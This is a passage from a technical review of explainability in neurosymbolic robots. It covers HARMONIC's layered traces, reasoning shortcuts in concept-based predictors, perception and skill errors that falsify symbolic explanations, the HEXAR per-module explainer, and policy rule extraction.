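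The comparison is loose. The percentage is a reason for recommending the procedure, and the patient can ask where it came from. When a learned component detects an object or steers around a couch, it contributes a label or a movement, and knowing that a neural network produced it does not explain why. HARMONIC could still make the contributions clear in a weaker sense by marking each item on the panels with the component that produced it. Nirenburg and colleagues do not describe such marks, and because the panels leave out movement, they cannot show what any method contributed to it.

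A year later, the claims became stronger. In a September 2025 paper, Oruganti and colleagues write that people can trace, inspect, understand and formally verify every decision, from selecting goals down to "individual motor commands". That is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement that what drives the robots' movement is unexplainable.

The two statements would be compatible if the earlier one referred to what the panels show users and the later one to what an engineer could find by examining the system. An engineer could plausibly trace a motor command to the branch of the behaviour tree that issued it, but might still not understand the command. According to the 2025 paper, behaviour trees activate learned policies as well as controllers based on explicit models. If a policy moved the gripper, the trace would end at the policy and the numbers it produced. Formal verification would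 be harder still, and the paper contains no example of it for motor commands. Its evaluation consists of two demonstrations, which Oruganti and colleagues describe as qualitative.

*Why Cognitive Robotics Matters* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2026) lists what HARMONIC's library of skills can contain: state machines, direct actions, classical controllers, learned policies and vision-language-action models. The September 2025 paper described architectures based on vision-language-action models as "opaque and uninspectable". HARMONIC would use such a model for a particular skill and leave the planning to OntoAgent. This limits how much of the robot's behaviour is opaque, but it does not make the model itself any easier to inspect.

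The 2026 paper claims "full traceability" for OntoAgent and says that every command can be traced to a justification in its knowledge base. This claim is more defensible because it covers only the commands that the strategic layer issues. A glossary on the project's website makes the restriction a little clearer. There, Oruganti and colleagues define explainability in terms of traces of "cognitive processing", which the strategic layer carries out in HARMONIC. But the paper also states that a single verified trace fully characterises how the system behaves in a given scenario. For that to be true, the trace would also have to determine what the tactical layer does, and the robot could easily take different paths in two searches with the same strategic trace.

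The demonstrations also avoid one of the most difficult steps to explain, recognising unmarked objects. In the ship maintenance scenario that both papers use, a robot has to find a thermostat. The 2025 version identifies objects by QR codes, and the 2026 version uses similar camera-readable markers, with learned visual recognition planned for later. If someone asks why the robot believes that an object is a thermostat, it can point to the marker. A robot that had to recognise an unmarked thermostat on a crowded shelf would not have such an easy answer, so these demonstrations are weak evidence of how well HARMONIC could explain its decisions if it used learned perception.

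### Why the robot hands over the search

The ship scenario also shows why a well-designed strategic layer might deliberately give up control of a search. A mechanic named Daniel tells the robot that an engine is overheating. The robot looks up possible causes in its world model and suggests a blocked pipe or a faulty thermostat, giving them equal weight. It then finds in the maintenance logs that the thermostat is too old. Daniel asks for a new one. The robot does not know what the thermostat looks like, so it asks him, and it recalls where the stores are from its memory of past events. A person can follow all of these steps in OntoAgent's trace.

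The robot now has two commands that could take it to the stores. WAYPOINT sends it along a stored path to given coordinates. The strategic layer has to watch the incoming perception data in the meantime and send a STOP command when the thermostat comes into view. SEARCH leaves all of this to the tactical layer, which moves the robot, looks for matching objects and stops when it detects one. (The apartment robots also used waypoints, but there the tactical layer managed the search, as it does under SEARCH.)

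WAYPOINT would keep more of the search in the strategic layer, where it would show up in the trace, but that layer is too slow. If the robot travels at half a metre per second and the strategic layer needs two seconds to interpret an image and respond, the robot will be a metre past the thermostat when the STOP command arrives. Oruganti and colleagues also found that when language models replaced OntoAgent, the robot did not recover from a wrong choice of command in any trial.

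OntoAgent chooses SEARCH. The tactical layer first looks for anything that resembles a thermostat, which is easier than looking for one with a particular label. When it finds a candidate, it stops the robot and sends the object's features to the strategic layer, which checks them against Daniel's description. The trace can therefore include the command to search the stores for a thermostat and the comparison that confirmed the find, but it does not cover how the robot moved through the stores in between.

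This is a good engineering decision, but it makes the robot's behaviour harder to explain. The robot could tell Daniel why it used SEARCH, but its strategic layer would have no information about why the search took so long or began at the far end of the room. A designer who wanted the trace to show as much of the robot's behaviour as possible might prefer WAYPOINT, but the robot might then drive past the thermostat.

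Even the justification for SEARCH depends on how people wrote the script. Oruganti and colleagues explain that the script encodes what each command requires, including which layer has to coordinate perception and movement. If the script encodes these requirements in a form that OntoAgent can reason about, the robot can tell Daniel that it chose SEARCH because the strategic layer could not have stopped it in time. If an engineer worked this out in advance and wrote SEARCH into the script, the robot can say only that its script specified SEARCH. The robot would choose SEARCH in both cases, so a successful search does not show which explanation it could give.

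The tactical layer could keep control of the search and still log the places it visited, the branches of the behaviour tree that took over and the objects it rejected. The timing problem does not prevent this, because a STOP command has to arrive almost immediately but a record of the search is still useful ten minutes later. The design for the nuclear waste rover already includes a similar arrangement. HARMONIC's robots keep sensor data and commands on the blackboard, so much of the information the log needs is already in one place.

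With a log like this, the robot could tell Daniel that it had checked two other thermostats first and had gone around a crate to avoid a collision. If a learned policy had chosen the rest of its path, the robot could tell him so, but not why the policy chose that path.

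## How learned perception and control can make a symbolic explanation wrong

When the ground vehicle decided that it had found Danny's keys, the panels showed the reason, which was that the keys' features matched his description. The robot could explain this comparison because its strategic layer made it, but the features came from the tactical layer. A robot with a learned detector might have got the features wrong, rejected the right keys and given an equally clear reason.

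Learned components supply many of the facts that the reasoner starts from and carry out many of the actions it chooses. An error in perception or control can therefore make an explanation false even if every step of the reasoning is correct.

### Perceived facts as unexplained premises

When the nuclear rover reports that it turned because there was an obstacle, the explanation is faithful only to the symbolic computation and leaves out why the detector registered an obstacle. Marra and colleagues, who make this distinction, also consider a neurosymbolic model interpretable by design only if its reasoning is not too complex and each symbol has the same meaning in the model's neural and symbolic parts.

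The simplest cause of a false premise is a perception error. Suppose a plan depends on four perceived facts: the door is open, the corridor is clear, the object on the table is a cup, and the cup is empty. If the robot gets each fact right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four right with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Nearly one explanation in five would then rest on at least one false premise. With ten facts, the probability of getting them all right falls to about 60%.

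The errors probably won't be independent, since bad light could spoil several detections at once. But this can't make it much less likely that all the facts are right. If four facts are each right 95% of the time, the chance that all four are right is about 81% with independent errors, and between 80% and 95% however the errors are related.

A more serious problem is that people tend to ask about unusual events. Suppose a rover's obstacle detector is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is an obstacle, and one camera frame in a hundred contains an obstacle. In 10,000 frames, it will report 95 of the 100 real obstacles and 495 that do not exist, so only about 16% of its reports will be true. Checking several frames before turning should help a good deal. But an operator who asks why the rover turned is asking about one of these reports, and the detector's overall accuracy is a poor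 guide to whether that report was true.

The trace may also omit how uncertain the robot was. If the robot stores probable observations as true, as Sridharan's architecture does, an explanation built from them presents doubtful and obvious obstacles as equally certain. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a perception component that classifies an object as a pedestrian should also give its evidence, an estimate of its uncertainty, the place and time for which the classification holds, and the conditions under which it is likely to be reliable. If those conditions do not hold, it should report that the answer is unknown.

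This would let the rover add that the detector's output had been uncertain, or that fog had put the detector outside the conditions it was designed for. The operator still wouldn't learn why the detector fired, but would know which premise to doubt. This helps only if the uncertainty estimate is reliable. Marra and colleagues point out that restricting a network's output to values between 0 and 1 does not make it a probability.

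### Correct actions for the wrong reasons

A misdetection often makes the robot do something visibly wrong, so people have a chance to catch it. A reasoning shortcut is harder to notice because the system reaches correct conclusions using symbols whose learned meanings don't match their names.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens in neurosymbolic predictors. In these systems, a neural network estimates from an image which concepts are present, such as a pedestrian or a red light. A reasoning layer then applies rules to them to get an answer, such as "stop". Engineers usually train the network only on the final answers, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. They name the concepts and hope that the network will learn to use each one in the way its name suggests.

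Training may give the network no reason to match each symbol to the right object. Suppose the rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise may go. For one image, the network estimates the probability of a red light as 0.9 and of a pedestrian as 0.2. If the system treats the two as independent, the probability that it should stop is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8), or 0.92. Swapping the two estimates also gives 0.92. If the correct answer is "stop", training on that answer rewards both versions equally, even though one has confused a traffic light with a person.

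We can count how many such confusions the rule allows. There are four situations on the road, and the network can perceive each as any of the four. The table shows which perceptions lead to the right action.

| What is really there | Right action | Perceptions that produce it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |
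| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |
| Both | Stop | Red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |

Considering only networks that always perceive the same situation in the same way, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible mappings from the real situation to the perceived one. Of these, 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 always give the right action. One of the 27 is the intended mapping and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. This is a small case of a general result that Marconato and colleagues present:

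```
number of shortcuts = (number of mappings α for which
                       β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1
```

Here *g* is the real combination of concepts, α(*g*) is the combination that the network perceives, and β is the rule that turns concepts into an action. The number of mappings that fit the training data depends on the rule and on which combinations the data contains. All 27 mappings fit even if the data contains every combination of pedestrians and red lights, so more data of the same kind would not rule any out. If the data had no examples of a pedestrian and a red light together, the last row of the table would allow all four perceptions, and the number of mappings would rise to 36.

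Suppose the car stops and says it stopped for a pedestrian. In 18 of the 27 mappings, it would sometimes give this explanation when there was only a red light. No amount of correct driving under this rule can therefore show that the explanation is true. This doesn't mean that the explanation has a two-thirds chance of being unreliable, because training does not pick mappings at random.

The usual check for faithfulness would not expose the problem either. If an engineer deletes the fact "there is a pedestrian" and runs the reasoner again, the car decides to go. The trace passes because the decision depended on that symbol, but the check cannot show whether the symbol had anything to do with pedestrians.

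Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts are harmless if people only want accurate answers that comply with the rules, such as a car stopping when it should. Shortcuts become dangerous when somebody reuses the concepts. In one of their examples, somebody puts a network that perceives pedestrians as red lights into an autonomous ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance then decides to drive on when there are people in the road.

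Shortcuts also weaken formal proofs. An engineer might prove that a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian. But if the proof uses the trained network to define "pedestrian", it guarantees only that the vehicle stops when the network labels something a pedestrian.

### How often shortcuts appeared in experiments

Networks may not learn the shortcuts that a rule allows. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, using three methods of combining networks and rules: DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. They began with two simple tasks whose training data covered every combination of concepts. For each method, they trained networks until they had 30 that fitted the answers almost perfectly, then checked what the concepts meant.

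In the first task, the system had to determine whether three bits contained an odd number of ones. All of the successful networks had learned shortcuts. This is not surprising, since each answer is compatible with four combinations of bits, so 65,536 mappings always give the right answer. In the second task, the system added two handwritten digits. The share with shortcuts was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks.

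The researchers then restricted the networks so that each perceived concept could depend only on the corresponding real one, a property called disentanglement. For digits, one way to do this is to show the network one digit at a time. The share of networks with shortcuts fell to zero for every method on both tasks.

However, disentanglement was not enough when the training data left out some combinations. In another addition task, the networks were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, with even digits always paired with even and odd with odd. The three methods had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100, of between 85 and 99 on the sums but no more than 0.3 on the digits. A system with these scores could give the correct total, 12, but explain it by saying that the digits are 5 and 7 when both are wrong.

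The most relevant test for robots used BDD-OIA, a set of images from real driving scenes. The system reasoned over 21 concepts to predict which of four actions (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right) were permissible. The researchers used DeepProbLog because it guarantees the answers comply with the rules. The table gives the average F1 scores on test images. The entropy penalty pushes the network toward using the whole range of concepts.

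| What the system learned from | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and an entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action labels and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action labels, concept labels and an entropy penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Shortcuts do not account for the whole gap between 39.4 and 100. Even the network that learned the concepts directly from labels scored only 60.3, so many of the concepts were hard to recognise, and the researchers found that some of the labels were poor. The difference of about 21 points between the first and last rows better indicates how much the system lost by learning concepts only through actions. The first row also has a better action score than any row with concept labels, so an engineer who chose a system by that score would have picked one with much less reliable explanations.

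These systems classified images and did not control robots. Many robots also use detectors trained on labelled pictures of the objects, which makes shortcuts much less likely. The risk is greatest when engineers train perception through the rules, using only task success as feedback. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 overview that it is hard to tell how common shortcuts are in real applications.

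### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to label the concepts. In the driving test, this raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about three. The main drawback is the amount of labelling it can take. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations, although the rules exclude some of them. Foundation models could produce labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that they can get even basic concepts wrong.

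Another version needs only a few labelled examples of each concept. The network uses them as prototypes and classifies new images by how similar they are to these examples. If the concepts form clearly separate clusters, one example of each can in theory remove as many shortcuts as full labelling. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled example per concept. It seems reasonable to assume separate clusters for handwritten digits, but less so for "the road is clear", which can look very different from one image to the next.

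Engineers can also change the rules. If they add that a traffic light is never red and green at once, the network can no longer classify a pedestrian as a red light in a scene where the light is green. This takes little work when a suitable rule exists, but nobody can add a rule to arithmetic to help a network tell digits apart.

Another option is to train the same concepts on several tasks. Suppose a network learns from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both totals right. If it also has to predict the products, 20 and 6, this reading fails. A network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets 9 and 20, and it can swap the 2 and the 3 in the same way, so Marconato and colleagues are not quite right that only the correct reading now fits. Even so, in the 2023 experiments, which used three pairs of digits, adding products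 to the sums raised concept scores from about zero to above 98 for all three methods. The difficulty is finding a second task that separates the right concepts and then collecting labels for it.

Some remedies need no additional labels. One requires the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which makes it less likely to merge two different things into one symbol. But a network that consistently swaps pedestrians and red lights can reconstruct the image just as well. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) connect the network to the rules by tying each of its outputs to exactly one logical statement. They report significantly fewer shortcuts than with earlier methods, although their experiments used variants of the handwritten digit tasks.

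The 2025 overview lists ten kinds of remedy and their results on different benchmarks. For the driving data, it reports that four of them, including concept labels and prototypes, did not prevent every shortcut, and that the other six have not been tested. So none of the ten is known to make a driving system's concepts reliable enough to use in an explanation.

Engineers can check in advance whether a task is risky by using a program called countrss, which estimates how many shortcuts a set of rules and data allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem and traces them to symmetries in the rules, such as the one between pedestrians and red lights. It also shows that checking pairs of concepts is not enough, because three or more concepts may be permuted in a cycle even if no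 two can be swapped.

Engineers can train several copies of an existing system and compare the concepts each one detects. If the copies produce the same actions but detect pedestrians differently, at least one has learned the wrong concept. Matching detections are less informative because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

### Plans describe effects and skills choose movements

The other source of error is how the robot turns a decision into movement. A step in a plan usually names an intended effect. For example, the belief tracing rule for putting down an object specifies where the object ends up, but not the arm's path, the grip force or the moment of release. In many robots, a learned skill determines these details.

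A skill may not achieve the effect that the robot's rules predict. Mota and Sridharan's robot explained its belief that the white block was on the green can by saying that it had put the block there. Suppose the gripper opened too early and the block slid onto the table. Unless the robot checked the result with its camera, it would still infer from its rules that the block was on the can, and it would give the same explanation even though it had not put the block there.

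*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) gives reasons to expect learned policies to fail. They meet conditions that differ from their training, and their errors compound. A small mistake can put the arm in a position that the training examples did not cover, where another mistake is more likely. Agia develops separate ways of detecting erratic movement and lack of progress. Lack of progress would be especially easy to miss in a trace, because the robot can keep moving plausibly while the current step of the plan stays the same.

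The arithmetic for perceived facts also applies to skills. If a plan uses four skills that each work 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, all four will work about 81% of the time. If the plan also depends on the four perceived facts from before, the chance that every fact is true and every skill works is about 66%.

An explanation can mislead even when the skill succeeds. Suppose a robot puts a mug on a table and its arm passes close to a person's face. When she asks why it swung its arm at her, the robot answers that it was putting the mug on the table. This accurately describes the plan, but the plan only required the mug to end up on the table, and the arm could have taken many other paths. She might reasonably conclude that the arm had to pass so close to her, or that the robot had considered her safety and judged the path acceptable. But the policy may have learned a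 wide swing from demonstrations in a room where a shelf was in the way.

Zheng and colleagues call the general problem the symbolic–physical gap. The robot turns sensor data into symbols, uses the symbols to make a decision and turns the decision into physical control. It can lose information at each stage. In the example of the mug, the planner may have had no symbol for the distance between the arm and the person's face. Without one, it could not require the arm to keep away from her or explain why the arm did not.

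### When a safety reflex overrides the plan

Sometimes the robot's movement does not come from the plan. Zheng and colleagues recommend a Simplex architecture for machines with learned controllers. The learned controller normally drives the machine, but if a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, a simpler, verified controller takes over or a protective mechanism blocks the command. Similarly, the collision branches in HARMONIC's behaviour trees take priority over commands from the strategic layer.

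Suppose Danny's ground vehicle is going to search the entryway when a cat runs in front of it. The collision branch makes it swerve, and it knocks over a vase. Danny asks why it drove into the vase. If the explanation system has access only to the strategic layer, the best answer it can find is that the robot was going to the entryway because Danny had last seen his keys there. That is true, but it does not explain the swerve, and Danny might conclude that the robot considered his keys more important than his vase.

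The effect on the explanation depends on how the safety mechanism intervenes. Marra and colleagues describe "shields", which can restrict, repair or reject an agent's actions according to a formal specification. If a shield rejects a command, the plan may list an action that never took place. If it repairs the command, the robot does something its planner did not choose. More subtly, if a shield restricts the robot by forbidding the direct route and a learned policy picks one of the remaining routes, the robot may appear to prefer a longer route.

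An override is often much easier to explain than a learned movement, because it can come from an explicit rule, such as keeping a minimum distance from people. The robot could tell Danny that it swerved to avoid a collision and that this interrupted its trip to the entryway. The tactical layer would only have to report that the collision branch had taken over. Leaving this out seems especially unwise, since a short message would prevent a false explanation.

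The message would be only as reliable as the detector that identified the cat. Marra and colleagues note that a shield's guarantees also depend on assumptions about what the robot perceives.

### Explaining the two levels separately

An engineer could respond to these problems by using the reasoner to explain the plan and a second method to explain the detector or the policy. Weber and Wermter discuss PeCoX, a framework that divides explanation this way, with one module for goals, beliefs and intentions and another for perception.

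This still leaves the listener to connect the two explanations. Weber and Wermter objected to this in 2020, arguing that a hybrid agent's perceptions affect which goals it adopts and how it behaves.

Suppose NICO hands someone a tomato instead of an apple. The first module explains that NICO picked up the object because the person had asked for an apple. The second produces a picture of the table with the tomato highlighted. Both explanations may be faithful, but the person still has to work out that the highlighted region led to the label "apple", that the label became a belief, and that the belief made the tomato the target of the grasp. She also has to rule out the possibility that NICO identified the tomato correctly but moved its hand to the wrong place.

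The influence can also run in the other direction. In the ship scenario, the tactical layer searched for anything that resembled a thermostat because of a command from the strategic layer to find one. An explanation of why the robot stopped at a particular object would need to mention both the resemblance and the command.

Weber and Wermter's position paper does not test whether listeners fail to make these connections. For some questions, one level of explanation is probably enough. Someone who asks why NICO wanted an apple doesn't need to hear about its image classifier. But someone who asks why it picked up a tomato instead usually can't tell which level caused the mistake, so they don't know which explanation to ask for.

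A robot could give a short joined explanation, such as "You asked for an apple, my camera system labelled this object an apple, and I picked it up." To do so, it must be able to trace which detection produced the belief, which belief the plan used and which command moved the hand. Even a robot that can explain each module well may lack this information.

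## Methods for explaining the learned components

NICO's mistake with the tomato could have started in its vision system, its planner or its hand. An explanation system therefore needs to explain each module and decide which explanation answers the question. Love and colleagues built such a system, HEXAR, and tested it on a real robot.

### One explainer for each module

HEXAR ran on a TIAGo robot that did household tasks in a studio apartment, such as carrying objects from one room to another. Each of the robot's five modules had its own explainer.

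| Module | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan, any errors and the status of each step |
| Navigation | A language model reads the logs of the navigation software |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model works out what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed |
| Speech | A template reports that the robot ran out of time to finish speaking |
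| Pizza recommender | A feature-importance method called LIME finds the ingredient that mattered most |

When someone asks a question, a selector first checks the robot's most recent plan. If the plan was invalid or a skill reported a failure, the selector uses the explainer for the module that failed. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

Love and colleagues devised 20 scenarios and caused most of the problems themselves, for example by putting obstacles in the robot's way or giving it a faulty plan. They recorded three runs of each scenario and asked three questions about each run, from "What happened?" to more specific questions such as "Why did it take you so long?" They compared the resulting 180 explanations with 180 from a single language model given the same information, and 180 from a system in which all five explainers answered every question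 and a language model combined their answers. An explanation counted as accurate only if it identified the true cause and included no false statement.

| | HEXAR | All five explainers | Single language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the true cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Accurate | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 10.1 s | 7.9 s |

The five explainers together found the true cause almost as often as HEXAR did, but also added many false statements. In one scenario, the robot could not move because it was plugged into its charger. The combined answer gave this reason but falsely added that the plan had been wrong. Love and colleagues trace most of these additions to the planner's explainer, which reported faults in plans that had none. The selector therefore helped mainly by skipping explainers for modules that had worked properly.

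The single language model did about as well as HEXAR on planning and navigation. It did much worse on questions about asking a person for help, where HEXAR had the causal model. Eight of the 20 scenarios involved that skill, so a different mix could have produced a smaller gap.

Three of the co-authors labelled the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one, and they disagreed on only about 1% of the labels. They had usually planted the cause themselves, which left little room for opinion about what it was. Independent labellers would still have been better, and no users judged whether the explanations helped.

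A more important limitation is that the modules were fairly easy to explain. The navigation explainer worked from software logs, and its language model had a list of example problems that could appear in those logs. The causes in the navigation scenarios included an obstacle, a connected joystick and a charger. These are good answers to "Why didn't you get there?", but they don't show that HEXAR could explain why a neural policy steered left around a couch.

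The explanations also can't trace a failure further back than the perception system's output. In one scenario, the robot approaches a person badly because its estimate of the person's position keeps changing. The causal model can identify the unstable estimate as the cause, but it can't explain why the detector was unstable.

The selector picked the right explainer 179 times out of 180. Its one error was treating a planning mistake as a navigation problem. However, it depends partly on modules reporting their own failures. If NICO labels a tomato as an apple and picks it up smoothly, every skill may report success, and the selector would then have to rely on the wording of the question alone.

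### What feature importance adds

LIME is the only method in HEXAR designed for opaque models. It makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. That model's weights show which parts of the input mattered most. Suppose a recommender picks a margherita with a probability of 0.9. If removing mozzarella from the list of ingredients lowers this to 0.3 and removing basil lowers it only to 0.8, LIME would probably rank mozzarella first.

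Love and colleagues used LIME in HEXAR to explain a pizza recommender, which was a decision tree trained on a small set of recipes. A program could have printed the branch that the tree followed, which would have been the actual reason for the recommendation. Their choice was reasonable because they wanted to show that HEXAR could accommodate different techniques, but it is a weak test of whether LIME can explain a network that steers a robot from camera images.

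Using LIME to explain the robot's path around a couch would be harder, partly because a highlighted patch of pixels is ambiguous. If LIME greys out the leg of the couch, the network receives an image unlike anything in its training, and its response may reveal little about how it normally works. A path also consists of many small movements. LIME might find that the couch leg affected a slight turn at one moment, although the robot had committed to that side of the couch two seconds earlier. Feature importance does not identify when the robot chose a side, which is the choice the person wanted to know about.

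### Fitting readable rules to a policy

The simple model inside LIME is a surrogate for a single decision, but researchers can also fit a surrogate to a whole policy. Veronese (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, summarises her earlier work with a driving agent that had learned by trial and error. She recorded its runs and extracted rules for socially acceptable driving using inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. A planner that used these rules performed about as well as the original agent.

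That is a good result for the planner, but it doesn't show that the rules explain the agent, because two drivers can be equally safe and fast while making different decisions at many junctions.

A related method comes from mobile networks rather than robotics. *SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) translates the numbers that a learned agent receives and produces into symbols. For example, `inc(users, Q4)` means that the number of users has increased and is in the top quarter of its values. It then counts how often each action follows another and draws the results as a graph. The graph might show that the agent often switches between the middle and high frequency bands.

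This describes a habit without explaining it. The symbols also merge situations that the agent may treat differently, because two values in the same quarter get the same symbol. Duttagupta and colleagues acknowledge that some detail is lost and recommend choosing symbols to suit the purpose of the explanation. They assessed how compact and clear the explanations were, which concerns their usefulness to a reader rather than their accuracy about the agent. They also used the symbols to replace some of the agent's actions with ones that had worked better in similar situations, which raised the median total reward by 12%. The symbols are therefore useful for controlling the agent, but the agent need not have used anything like them itself.

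To find out how well a surrogate matches a policy, researchers can measure its fidelity:

```
fidelity = steps on which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action
           ÷ all steps tested
```

For a robot arm, someone also has to decide how close two movements must be to count as the same, and a looser tolerance makes any surrogate look better.

A surrogate with high fidelity can still make the errors that matter most to users. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a robot's policy on 950 of 1,000 steps, a fidelity of 95%. If 40 of the 1,000 steps surprised a person watching the robot, the surrogate might agree with the policy on only 10 of those 40.

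| Steps | Total | Surrogate agrees | Surrogate disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised the person | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Did not surprise the person | 960 | 940 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

If the person asks about the 40 surprising steps, the surrogate's description is wrong for 30 of them (75%). These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Matching the policy in common situations improves the fit most, but people tend to ask about uncommon ones. Measuring fidelity separately on the steps people ask about would therefore be more informative.

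The robot could also compare the surrogate with the policy at the step in question before it answers. In the example, this would prevent the 30 wrong explanations but leave 30 of the person's 40 questions unanswered.

Even the other 10 explanations could be wrong. For example, a car's policy might brake because the car in front has its brake lights on, while the surrogate predicts braking because the traffic light is red. They agree on the action, so this step raises the fidelity score even though the surrogate gives the wrong reason. Fidelity in this sense measures agreement about behaviour, which is weaker than what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by a faithful explanation.

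Veronese writes that the field lacks principled ways to measure how well symbolic rules match a neural policy. She plans to develop measures of agreement, coverage and consistency across states.

### Letting the rules make the decisions

An engineer can let rules extracted from a network control the agent, rather than use them only to describe the network. The rules then describe the policy exactly because they are the policy, but the agent may perform worse.

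*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) describes agents that play the Atari games Pong and Boxing. A learned detector finds the objects on the screen, and fixed formulas calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed. A neural policy learns to play from these relations. A method called ECLAIRE then converts the policy into if-then rules, which play the game in its place.

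For each game, the table gives average scores for the set-up whose rule-based player did best when using the learned detector. The maximum score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

| Game and source of object positions | Neural policy | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, true positions | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| Pong, learned detector | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| Boxing, true positions | 93.0 | 91.2 |
| Boxing, learned detector | 65.0 | 51.8 |

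Using rules lowered the score modestly in Pong. In Boxing, the learned detector lowered it more than the rules did. But these set-ups were favourable. With a smaller network and a longer list of relations, the Pong score fell from 17.0 to −15.8 when the rules replaced the network, even though they were given the true positions. A player that moves at random scores −20.7. Each average comes from only five episodes.

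The rules were not easy to read either. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that there were many rules with long conditions, and that several could apply at once and recommend different actions. ECLAIRE settles such conflicts by majority vote.

Suppose 60 rules apply at one moment in Pong, and 33 of them recommend moving up while 27 recommend moving down. A person can read any one rule, but no single rule is the reason the paddle moved up. An accurate list of all 60 would explain the decision completely, but hardly anyone could use it. To find out what would have changed the decision, a reader would have to work out which rules stop applying, and which others start, as the ball moves.

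The rules can also be arbitrary in a way that MYCIN's were not. A doctor who gave MYCIN's builders a rule usually had a medical reason for it, even if nobody recorded it. If ECLAIRE produces a rule that applies when the ball is more than 12.7 pixels above the paddle, the number comes from fitting the network, and there may be no further reason for it.

Errors in the detector also carry over into the rules. In a third game, Skiing, the detector labelled many trees as the player, so a readable rule about the player's distance from a tree could actually describe the distance between two trees.

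### Learning only the rules that are missing

Mota and Sridharan give learning a smaller role. Their robot starts with rules that people wrote and learns new ones when those rules turn out to be incomplete.

The robot predicts the result of each action and compares it with what it observes. If an expected result does not occur, its model may lack a condition, and if something unexpected occurs, the model may lack an effect. The robot then simulates the action from different starting states and builds a decision tree that separates the cases with the mismatch from those without it. Branches with enough support become candidate rules. The robot tests these on new examples and keeps the ones it finds repeatedly. A rule loses strength if the robot stops using it, and the robot eventually deletes it.

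To test this, Mota and Sridharan removed five rules from the knowledge base and ran the learning procedure 20 times. When only exact matches to the original rules counted as correct, precision was 69.2% and recall was 78.3%. When rules with superfluous conditions also counted, precision was 96% and recall was 95.1%.

In one case, the robot learned that it no longer holds an object after putting it down, provided that it isn't holding some other object. The condition about the other object is superfluous, but the rule gives correct predictions in ordinary use. If the robot cited that condition in an explanation, though, a listener could reasonably think that it mattered.

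Unlike the rules in Pong, these rules improved performance. In the real scenes, they eliminated incorrect plans and raised the share of optimal plans from 33% to 89%. In the simulated scenes, which contained more objects, they also eliminated incorrect plans, but only 24% of the plans were optimal. Most of the rest took extra steps or assumed an unnecessary exception to a default.

The test was somewhat favourable to the robot because it already had the symbols needed for the missing rules ("on", "below" and "in hand") and only had to rediscover how they were related. A robot with no symbol for "slippery" could not learn the rule that slippery objects fall out of its gripper, although it might find a clumsy substitute based on colour or shape.

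The new rules also don't explain the parts of the robot that were already opaque. The robot still uses neural networks to judge whether objects are hidden or stable when the rules don't give an answer, and separate algorithms to plan the arm's movements. Mota and Sridharan estimate that the robot made errors in about 15% of cases when recognising spatial relations and in another 15% when handling objects, and better rules for stacking blocks don't explain either kind of error.

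### Plan steps around a neural controller

Another method keeps the neural controller and tells it which step of a readable plan to carry out. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a vision-language-action model. A hand-written grammar converts the instruction "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it", for example, into three steps: pick up the bowl, place it in the drawer and close the drawer. The controller receives the original instruction and the current step.

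The robot moves to the next step only if a neural classifier labels the current one complete and a symbolic check does not rule this out. For picking up, the check requires that the robot has told the gripper to close and that its fingers are still apart, which suggests something is between them. For placing, the robot must have held something during the step and then opened the gripper. The robot never skips a step or returns to an earlier one.

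This robot can explain that it is moving towards the drawer because it has picked up the bowl and the next step is to put it away. It can also give the evidence that it has picked something up. But the check behind that evidence uses only the gripper, not the camera, so it would also pass if the robot had picked up a mug. The robot has no symbolic check for opening and closing drawers and relies on the classifier alone.

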